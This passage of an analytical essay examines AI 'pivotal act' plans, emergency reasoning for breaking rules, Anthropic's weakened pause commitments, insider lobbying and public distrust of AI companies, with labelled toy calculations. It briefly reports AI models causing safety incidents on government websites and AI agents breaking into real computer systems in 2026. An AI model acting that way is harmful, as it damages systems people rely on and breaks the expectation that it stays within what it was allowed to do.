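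If Yudkowsky's forecast of six capable actors is right, the unilateralist's curse would apply to them. If all six could attempt an act worth −1, the basic model gives a 65% chance that at least one would. He would answer that inaction is worse, and the value of an act does depend on the alternative. A developer that gives its attempt a 10% chance of ending well should go ahead if it thinks humanity's chance is otherwise 5%, but not if it thinks the chance is 60%. Yudkowsky is so pessimistic about the alternative that he would accept an AI with just under a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, as long as it completed the task. Specialists disagree widely about humanity's odds without such an act, so the developer that acts first is likely to be one of the most pessimistic about those odds.

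### Harm from the intention alone

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that such a plan does damage even if nobody ever carries it out. Other developers hear of it when employees change jobs, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder to avoid becoming victims. In the race models, this kind of rise in enmity makes the race much more dangerous. The organisation with the plan suffers too, because it has to hire people who are comfortable with a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and these people begin to distrust one another as the organisation grows. If they ever get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

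Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AI. He doesn't think it follows that the first developer must stop them by force. Well before AGI, that developer will probably have surprising systems it can show to neutral, influential people, who can then help regulate the technology. He also thinks humanity should have emergency ways to shut down runaway AI, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build them.

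Critch bases all this on reasoning and on his experience of the field, where he had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated such acts, but he has no measurements of the damage. A commenter objected that these people had considered governments but doubted that anyone could persuade them, and that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan. The White House Accord and company heads' calls for a slowdown have since somewhat strengthened Critch's case, but a voluntary accord falls far short of what Yudkowsky thinks is necessary.

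Critch's second post of 2022, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes reaching the same goal through many institutions. He imagines a worldwide system that detects and shuts down rogue AI, with different states and companies building different parts. Because the change would come in pieces, nobody would have to fear that one laboratory was about to remake the world. He claims that this approach is safer and more practical than a single act, but not that it would succeed.

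Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the system, how it would watch every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He is right that sharing out the work doesn't make it peaceful, but it does change who can make the mistake. If any one of five institutions could launch a system alone, the chance of a harmful launch would be 58%. If all five had to approve, that chance would be about one in 10,000, but a good system would be rejected 58% of the time. Under majority rule, the chance of approving a harmful system would be about 3%, as would the chance of rejecting a good one. A distributed plan therefore needs a stated voting rule, which Critch doesn't give, and voters who don't all share the same assumptions.

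### Drastic acts from 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman's dismissal is the best-known case that people connect with fear of an AI breakthrough. OpenAI's board removed him as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. Reuters reported that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a powerful discovery shortly before the dismissal, but a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

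There is no good evidence that the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman expected an imminent takeoff. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a law firm's review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to worries about safety or the pace of development. The company had commissioned the review and published only a summary, so it isn't conclusive. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, also described a loss of trust. She said that he had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about safety procedures, so safety played some part. The directors acted lawfully and by majority vote. Their decision failed partly because they had hardly consulted the employees and investors whose cooperation they needed.

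Fear of extinction is easier to document in an attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Police accuse a Texas man of throwing a petrol bomb at the house, and nobody was hurt. *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that writings attributed to him had described growing fears about AI for months. Investigators were still looking in June for a woman who might have helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July. If the writings are his, they suggest that he feared extinction, but they don't show that he expected a fast takeoff.

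Another alarm came in 2025, when the former leader of the protest group Stop AI disappeared after hinting at violence against OpenAI. In *You can't trust violence*, an opponent of such violence describes phoning AI companies to warn their security teams. The former leader's disappearance was not itself an attack, and this account doesn't establish what he believed about takeoff speed.

Critics link these events to the way people talk about AI. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, argued that if prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised when someone turns to extreme acts. Pause AI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, answered that it vets its volunteers and controls its message to keep extreme views out. Someone quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)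 thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a licence for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation needs constant work.

Both concerns are reasonable, but one attack isn't enough evidence to tell how much the rhetoric contributed. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz says that most leading figures worried about AI have condemned violence for years, except when a state uses force to enforce the law. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. It fits the remedy of deferring to the group, because a law lets many people argue about the use of force beforehand, while a lone attacker decides for everyone. The distinction offers less protection between countries, where the government most willing to use force can still act alone.

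## Spotting emergency reasoning and setting limits on it

People who defend drastic measures, whether by a lone actor or a government, tend to argue that everything is at stake, time is short, and following the ordinary rules would mean losing, so the rules must be set aside. A laboratory could use this argument to justify misleading a regulator, or a government to justify destroying a rival's data centres. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can easily believe every step of the argument, since courts and legislatures take months and the takeoff may take weeks.

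The argument is sometimes right, as when a neighbour breaks down the door of a burning house. But it is very hard to refute by pointing to the harm that breaking the rule would do. Suppose a laboratory's leaders think that lying to a regulator would raise humanity's chance of survival by a hundredth of a percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that is worth

$$0.0001 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 800{,}000$$

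lives on average. A critic says that the lie will cost 1,000 lives. The lie still wins by 800 to 1, and it would break even if it improved the odds by only one in 8 million. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, and anyone who also counts future generations can justify far more than a lie.

The critic's mistake is to treat the cost as fixed. The lie might also make survival less likely, because the regulator would have caught a fatal flaw or because rivals find out and speed up. Let $q$ be the probability that the leaders have misjudged the situation, $g$ the gain in the chance of survival if they are right, and $h$ the loss if they are wrong. Ignoring the 1,000 lives, the lie is worth telling only if

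$$(1-q)\,g > q\,h.$$

The 8 billion no longer affects the calculation. If the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, the leaders must be more than 50% likely to be right, and if it is three times as large, more than 75%. Huge stakes are not evidence that the leaders are right, though they make being right more important.

### Supreme emergency

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Churchill. The danger must be imminent and far worse than an ordinary defeat, as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people would be. Both conditions are required, so the exception does not cover a country about to lose a province, or one whose murderous neighbour is still years from being able to attack.

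Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. He thought it might have been defensible while Britain stood alone against the Nazis and had no other way to strike at Germany. That justification ended once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Germany was no longer close to winning, but most of the bombing came later. Walzer also thought leaders who break the rule in a true emergency still do wrong and must bear the guilt.

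The philosopher Tony Coady objected that this exception favours states. If a country may kill civilians to save itself, a stateless people facing destruction can claim the same right, and Coady thought it safer to allow nobody the exception. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, ask why a rule that can yield to save a nation shouldn't yield whenever breaking it saves more lives than it takes. The bombing also shows that a real emergency doesn't make a measure effective. In August 1941 a British study of aerial photographs, the Butt Report, found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them.

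Anyone who believes that superintelligence could kill everybody will think the danger extreme enough to meet Walzer's standard. Imminence is harder to establish, because a takeoff can be fast and still be far away. If a takeoff would last only a few weeks, it would be too late to prepare once it was imminent, which is a good reason to prepare early. But most preparation doesn't require breaking any rules, so the planner still has to explain why a particular rule must be broken now.

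### What happens when someone declares a threat

Declaring an emergency has effects whether or not the danger is real. Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), studies these effects. They describe a "securitizing move," in which someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, says that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and asks for measures outside ordinary politics. The move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. Officials can then act with more secrecy and less debate than before.

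They generally prefer to return such issues to ordinary politics, where people can bargain and change their minds. Rita Floyd, a scholar of security ethics, thinks treating an issue as an emergency is sometimes right. In *The Morality of Security* (2019) she sets conditions for it, including a real threat to something worth protecting and a reasonable chance that the special measures will do better than the alternatives.

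The theory suggests asking whose agreement a fast-takeoff strategy needs. When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme, it had to persuade Congress, and Congress could refuse. A secret plan is shared with perhaps a dozen people, most of whom already agree with it. If they carried it out, they would be using emergency powers although nobody outside the group had accepted that there was an emergency.

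### Distrusting one's own exception

Yudkowsky himself makes one of the best arguments against emergency reasoning. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. He compares this to running on corrupted hardware. A selfish act looks noble to someone with this bias, so the fact that an act looks noble to them is weak evidence that it is. He therefore wants a rule against cheating to gain power even when cheating would help the tribe. If the rule only covered cheating that *seems* to help, people would answer that theirs really does.

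Yudkowsky thinks that results matter, and that people who let themselves break rules for good ends get worse results than people who don't. His evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument works without it as long as people tend to misjudge in their own favour.

A companion essay, Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), puts the point in terms of probability: when someone concludes that a terrible act is right, a mistake is much likelier than a real exception. To see how this could be true even of a careful person, suppose that breaking a serious rule is right in 100 of every 100,000 cases in which somebody considers it. A planner recognises 95% of these real exceptions and wrongly sees an exception in only 2% of the other cases. The planner will then find 95 real exceptions and 1,998 false ones, so the chance that any one of them is real is

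$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.5\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever real exceptions are much rarer than errors.

Yudkowsky thinks the planner can't fix this by redoing the calculation with the bias in mind, because the same bias can corrupt the second calculation. In the example, if a second person who was equally accurate and made independent errors agreed, the chance would rise from 4.5% to about 69%. The planner's own second attempt might hardly raise it. He also warns against waiting until one is tempted before deciding whether one is wise enough to make an exception.

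He gives another reason for firm rules: some acts, such as lying for a good cause, usually seem to work but occasionally go disastrously wrong in a way nobody had considered. He describes people urging him to lie about the future of AI to win supporters, apparently without having thought about what it takes to keep a lie from being discovered. He observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always argue for looser rules rather than stricter ones.

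Even so, Yudkowsky stops short of an absolute ban. In the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, killing eighteen people. A watchman had found the saboteurs on board and let them stay, but they didn't warn him. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to condemn the sabotage.

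### Lawful and private force

Yudkowsky also wants states to use force if necessary to prevent superintelligence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he proposes a treaty that would put the specialised chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. If North Korea stole chips, built a secret data centre and ignored diplomacy, he would have the treaty's members destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons but would accept the risk.

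He thinks lawful force differs from private violence because people can predict and avoid it. It comes from a few known sources, and anyone who obeys the rules is safe, whereas private violence can come from anybody. He adds that private violence wouldn't work, because another executive would replace the one attacked, and other companies would buy the chips that a ruined company no longer needed.

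One commenter on the essay accepts that predictable force is better but doubts that it always comes from states. The English Parliament fought Charles I in the name of laws that the king was breaking, and governments often use force arbitrarily. This is a fair correction, so the useful test is whether people knew the rule beforehand and could have obeyed it. A pivotal act by a laboratory would fail that test even if it stopped every rival.

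Using force under a treaty still relies on emergency reasoning, since it accepts some risk of nuclear war to avoid something worse. But the treaty's members would have agreed to that tradeoff before anyone was tempted to use force. For a country that never signed, the treaty would only be a threat from other countries, though at least a clear one.

### "Others would do worse"

AI companies use a milder form of the argument. A developer says that powerful AI is coming whatever the company does, that it is more careful than its rivals, and that it can influence safety research and laws only if it is among the leading developers. It concludes that it must keep up, even if the rules it has promised to follow require it to stop.

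Anthropic (2023) made such a promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing catastrophic risks. It committed to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, and said that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make its own acceptable. The policy allowed an exception much like Walzer's. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state's recklessness was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments and while making its case publicly as far as possible.

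Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version widened this exception to apply if any other developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME such promises made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

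Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models from the most capable state spies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise was distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a damaging pause, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He also expected that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look like a false alarm. In May 2025 the company had adopted stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk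 of its models helping to make chemical or biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

These are serious reasons, and a company that changes a promise openly behaves better than one that keeps it on paper and breaks it in a crisis. Williams and Freund came to a similar view after a rather negative first reaction. But Anthropic turned an exception for extreme emergencies into its normal policy before any emergency existed. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and Karnofsky didn't think the risk from existing models was high.

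The policy still contains conditional promises to delay. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if needed to match its competitors' safety, provided that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has strong safeguards. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. People usually have this situation in mind when they say that others would do worse, and in the race models it also appears to be among the most dangerous. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

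Each premise of the argument needs its own evidence. Rival developers can each believe they are the most careful, as with Tan's saviour premium. The claim that a developer achieves nothing by stopping alone is also too strong. In Gan's model, a laboratory that held back alone still lowered the risk, though Gan assumes its rivals are no more careless than it is.

Anthropic's claim to influence has better support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. But companies that imitate Anthropic can also follow it in the wrong direction, and Williams and Freund worry that they will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Yudkowsky would take the choice away from the companies. In The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, he says that some of Anthropic's employees are noticeably better than the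 rest of the field, but that the law should treat every developer the same.

The facts can change too. Karnofsky wrote that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible. Seven months later, the heads of several leading companies voiced support for one. A developer that still says others would do worse should therefore show that it has recently asked them to be more careful.

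### Who declares it, what ends it and who reviews it

The person who gains power from an emergency should not be the one who declares it. In the Roman Republic, a consul appointed a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, and nobody could appoint himself. Anthropic's policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead depends largely on comparisons with other developers. This is better than leaving approval to the chief executive, but both bodies belong to the company that wants to proceed. A stronger plan would name an outside body and define in advance what counts as an emergency, such as a particular test result that the body can check for itself.

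Emergency powers also need an end date. A Roman dictator served for at most six months. The United States declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than forty years later, so an end date does little if the person who holds the powers can extend them. Under the better rule in South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months, and every one after the first needs a 60% vote. The periods have to suit the danger, since a six-month limit would never take effect in a ten-week takeoff. Limiting every extension to 21 days would require three votes in that time.

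Review has to be fast as well. When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, the reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days, which is more than 40% of a ten-week takeoff. The requirement applies only to highly capable models whose public risk reports leave out important information, and Williams and Freund say that in the meantime Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework". A planner who expects a fast takeoff should choose the reviewers and give them access now, so that they can object within days.

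Some decisions may still be too urgent for anyone to review beforehand. The people who make them can keep a full record, hand it over as soon as the danger passes, and accept the legal consequences, much as Walzer expected of leaders who break the rules of war. A plan that promises them immunity or permanent secrecy removes one of the few reasons they have to make sure the emergency is real.

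## Counting the cost of closed-door strategy in trust

Followers of the insider strategy spend years getting to know the people who would make the decisions in an emergency, mostly out of public view. They don't usually say that an emergency has begun. A short expected takeoff makes this approach look sensible, because a law can take years to pass and a talk with the head of a laboratory takes an afternoon. And if AI will seem harmless until a few weeks before it becomes dangerous, campaigners have little to show the public beforehand. They can win over only people who accept an abstract argument, so they start with the ones who have power.

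Both reasons are weaker than they look. Even if a takeoff would last only ten weeks, there is plenty of time to build public support if it is ten years away. The public has also had more concrete evidence to consider since AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026.

Private influence can also come to light. Suppose a measure has a 40% chance of adoption if the private lobbying for it stays private, 10% if the press exposes the lobbying, and 25% if its supporters campaign openly from the start. Let $x$ be the chance of exposure. Working in private is better only if

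$$0.4(1-x) + 0.1x > 0.25, \quad\text{or}\quad x < 0.5.$$

If the chance of exposure is 20% a year, $x$ is 49% after three years and 59% after four. With these made-up figures, private persuasion suits a planner who expects the decision within about three years, however long the takeoff then lasts. So the choice depends on timelines at least as much as on takeoff speed.

Outsiders see the insiders as a well-connected group that warns of catastrophe and asks, often in private, for influence over the technology that would cause it. They can't check the group's motives, so they tend to judge it by what it stands to gain.

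### Gathering power and provoking resistance

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, gave a general account of this problem in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He calls an action structurally power-seeking if it tends to increase the actor's power, whatever the motive. His examples from AI safety include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, withholding research, and favouring job and grant applicants who already worry about AI. He thinks the AI safety community does more of this than most advocacy groups because it judges actions by their results, focuses on elites, and has many members who believe the rest of the world will act too late.

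Ngo argues that society resists people who gather power and largely ignores their stated reasons, since people who want power for selfish ends offer good reasons too. His examples of this resistance include criticism of billionaire funding and of unreleased models, and the rise of accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. He expects power struggles over AI to get harder as AI becomes more important, because people who are extremely good at winning them will join in.

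He advises doing work that outsiders can recognise as legitimate, such as informing the public or building safeguards against concentrated power. He would also care less about whether decision-makers already fear AI and more about whether they are competent. In a later addition, he warns against feeling responsible for *ensuring* a good outcome. People who feel this way try to control others, meet resistance, worry more, and seek more control. Someone who expects a fast takeoff, with no time to correct mistakes, is especially likely to feel this way.

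Several commenters applied Ngo's argument to Ngo himself. He hadn't mentioned in the post that he worked for OpenAI, a company that seeks far more power than any advocacy group and might benefit if safety advocates had less influence. He added a disclosure. In a way, the complaint supports his argument rather than refuting it, because his readers were judging him by his interests.

Another commenter thought the comparison with other groups rested on impressions, since the Sierra Club and the Fabian Society also wanted to reorganise society. Ngo admitted that he wasn't sure. Nobody has measured this, but his warning depends only on gathering power provoking resistance, not on AI safety seeking more power than other groups. Another objection is that the Gates Foundation raises huge sums and lobbies dozens of governments, so society must tolerate some kinds of power-seeking. That seems right,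 although conspiracy theories also spread about Bill Gates during the Covid pandemic. Ngo says that people can overrate bad publicity and lose more by avoiding it than they would have lost from it.

The most important disagreement in the comments is about what caused accelerationists to oppose AI regulation. One commenter expected them to fight it whatever safety advocates did, because the two groups want opposite things. Ngo replied that attacks on open-source AI had given scattered online enthusiasts a common enemy and helped turn them into an organised force. Both relied on anecdotes. Someone else observed that environmentalists could hardly have avoided a backlash, since their whole purpose was to make polluters pay. A later, harsher review of the post argued that in American politics any issue that gets enough attention splits the parties, so a more cooperative manner would have achieved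 little.

### Researchers on present-day harms

Some of the earliest complaints came from researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and the exploitation of data labelers. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in March 2023 to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on an earlier critique of language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power among a few people. Other critics added that talk of all-powerful AI was good advertising for the companies selling it.

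Researchers who worry about catastrophe reply that extinction would be far worse than any present harm, and that audits, incident reports and legal liability would help with both. The two sides also disagree on the factual question of whether attention to one danger takes attention from the other.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias or misinformation, and they remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't settle what happens in a senator's office, where one adviser may handle all AI issues and a meeting about extinction takes the place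 of a meeting about something else.

### Who pays the advisers

In October 2023, Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In the article's subheading, Politico said that the network was "potentially boxing out other worries" and benefiting AI companies with ties to it. One such tie is that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later led Anthropic's change of policy on pausing, is married to Anthropic's president.

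Another story, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, found that all three Senate offices the majority leader had chosen to look into AI had AI and biosecurity staff funded by Open Philanthropy. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that the network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

Supporters answered that the fellows fill a gap in technical expertise. Congress does lack people who understand AI, so this is a fair defence of having fellows, but it doesn't answer the complaint about one donor paying for so many of them. The critics' case is also incomplete, because Politico showed that fellows worked in these offices but not that they pushed other worries aside. Showing that would require comparing the hearings and bills from these offices with those from similar offices that had no fellows.

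In Fortune's newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence", although the fellowships recruited openly. An arrangement can therefore look secret if the public first hears of it from a reporter, even when anyone could have found out about it.

The story has also lasted. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* says the Horizon Institute, which runs one of the fellowships, got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan attack from the right, says a wider group of donors gave 99.8% of its political money to Democrats. Fellows who try to advise both parties now also have to deal with that criticism, and nothing they disclose about their own work would change where the donors' political money goes.

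### Officials and industry critics

*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Amodei attended a White House gathering in late September 2026 without mentioning that Anthropic's models had caused safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic answered that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. The industry says the government's reporting process is unclear.

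In the same month, Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary", an objection to saying too much in public. Anthropic's stock-market filing warned investors of "political backlash" over its stance on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). More openness might have satisfied the official who felt deceived, but probably not the senator.

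An AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted further damaged trust in the company when it leaked. The draft would have overridden state AI laws, a step Anthropic had broadly opposed, and a senior member of its policy staff later retreated from parts of it. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replace them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judges the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. If Anthropic had published the draft itself, it could have explained its compromises in advance rather than after its critics had seen the text.

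Amodei published his plan for pacing frontier AI openly on 30 November, but David Sacks still called it obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks co-chairs the president's science and technology council and is also a technology investor. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If outside tests and audits cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but half if it earns $20 million.

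The arithmetic is right, but a law can exempt small firms. California's SB 53, for example, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Exemptions have a drawback, since safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Sacks may have wanted few rules anyway. In September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

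People who do want regulation also distrust the AI companies proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on pacing, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but points out that Anthropic is winning that race, which is a problem even if Amodei's concern is genuine. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in *The New Republic*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it either. Both writers object to who is proposing the rules, and publishing the proposal in full doesn't answer that objection.

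The French developer Mistral complains about secrecy, warning in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral publishes its models' weights and competes with those companies, so its complaint may be both sincere and good for its business.

### The statement against Anthropic

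On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and condemns its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the centre accused Anthropic of dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, and warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.

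The signers are a mixed group. They include Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement. Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on AI's present-day harms, also signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 names by 24 November.

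People who want opposite policies can't all be objecting to Anthropic's policy goals for the same reason. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that they all recognise the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is close to what Ngo predicted, because the signers are reacting to the company's power and discounting its motives. But the statement's wording also helps people with opposing views sign it. It accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can read as too much regulation and a safety campaigner as too little. Some signers, including a co-founder of the rival developer xAI, also have commercial reasons to sign.

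The Center for AI Safety was not entirely straightforward about its part in the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that it "joined" the coalition, but its newsletter said six days later that it led the statement. The statement's website does list the centre's contact addresses.

Anthropic has responded to parts of this elsewhere. In February it justified dropping its pause commitment by pointing to less careful rivals. On lobbying, it cites its opposition to federal rules that override state laws but aren't rigorous themselves. On the race to self-improvement, Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

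Anthropic can also argue that it compares well with its rivals. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, although the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against it. But Anthropic's grade was a C+, and no company got an A in any category, so ranking first doesn't show that Anthropic is safe. Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, isn't sure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would do it worse, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice.

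### What the polls measure

Surveys show widespread distrust of AI companies but provide little evidence of its cause. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In results published in April 2025, 59% had little or none. Among 1,013 AI experts whom Pew surveyed separately, the figure was 55%, so the distrust doesn't come only from people who know little about AI. But 62% of the public also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Much of the distrust of AI companies may be a general distrust of large institutions, which no AI company could fix by being more open.

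Curi also mentions a 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which a majority of Americans saw AI as bad for society. That poll measured opinion of the technology, which people can dislike for reasons unrelated to closed-door strategy. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes part of the backlash to data centres' strain on local resources and to fears about electricity bills and jobs. Neither poll can show how much distrust the insider strategy has caused.

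### The case for working inside

Defenders of insider work argue first that it gives access to facts. METR's reviewers could see the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring only because the company let them read its internal risk report, and companies rarely share internal documents with people they regard as enemies.

Insiders can also affect decisions that outsiders never hear about. The public learned of Anthropic's six-week delay only because Amodei mentioned it, and protesters couldn't have asked the company to delay a training run they didn't know was coming. It isn't known whether safety staff pushed for the delay. The insider strategy is generally hard to judge because its successes are mostly hidden from the public, so its followers can overstate them and its critics can deny they exist.

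People also speak more frankly in confidence. A laboratory manager who would never admit publicly that a safety test had failed may tell a trusted colleague.

But access often requires giving something up. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Holly Elmore, who runs Pause AI's American branch, has written that many funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, avoided paying for public campaigns because these could reduce their influence with the companies. If she is right, the insider strategy has both competed with public campaigning and weakened it.

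People may also come to think like the company they set out to influence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026, described colleagues who understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly" (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*). His resignation suggests that inside and outside work can help each other. Public attention to AI risk surged afterwards (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*), presumably in part because he had seen the company from within. Company heads also called for a slowdown that week, so his resignation doesn't explain the whole surge. Insiders can also speak publicly without resigning. Amodei and another Anthropic founder, Jared Kaplan, signed a call, backed by more than 1,000 AI workers, for an international effort on ways to slow frontier development.

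### Separating secrecy from conflicting interests

If closed doors cause the distrust, a planner can regain trust by opening them. If the cause is a conflict of interests, the planner has to give something up, such as money or control. Most of the cases so far involve both, but a survey experiment could separate them. Researchers would show everyone the same proposal for AI audits and vary only how its sponsors wrote it and whether they would profit from it. Suppose support came out like this:

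| | Sponsor gains nothing | Sponsor profits |
|---|---|---|
| Written in public | 60% | 45% |
| Written in private | 52% | 25% |

In this invented result, privacy lowers trust by 8 points when the sponsor has nothing to gain and by 20 when it does. A charity could then work privately and lose little trust, while a company would lose much more. If privacy didn't lower trust in either case, critics who complain about closed doors would actually be objecting to something else.

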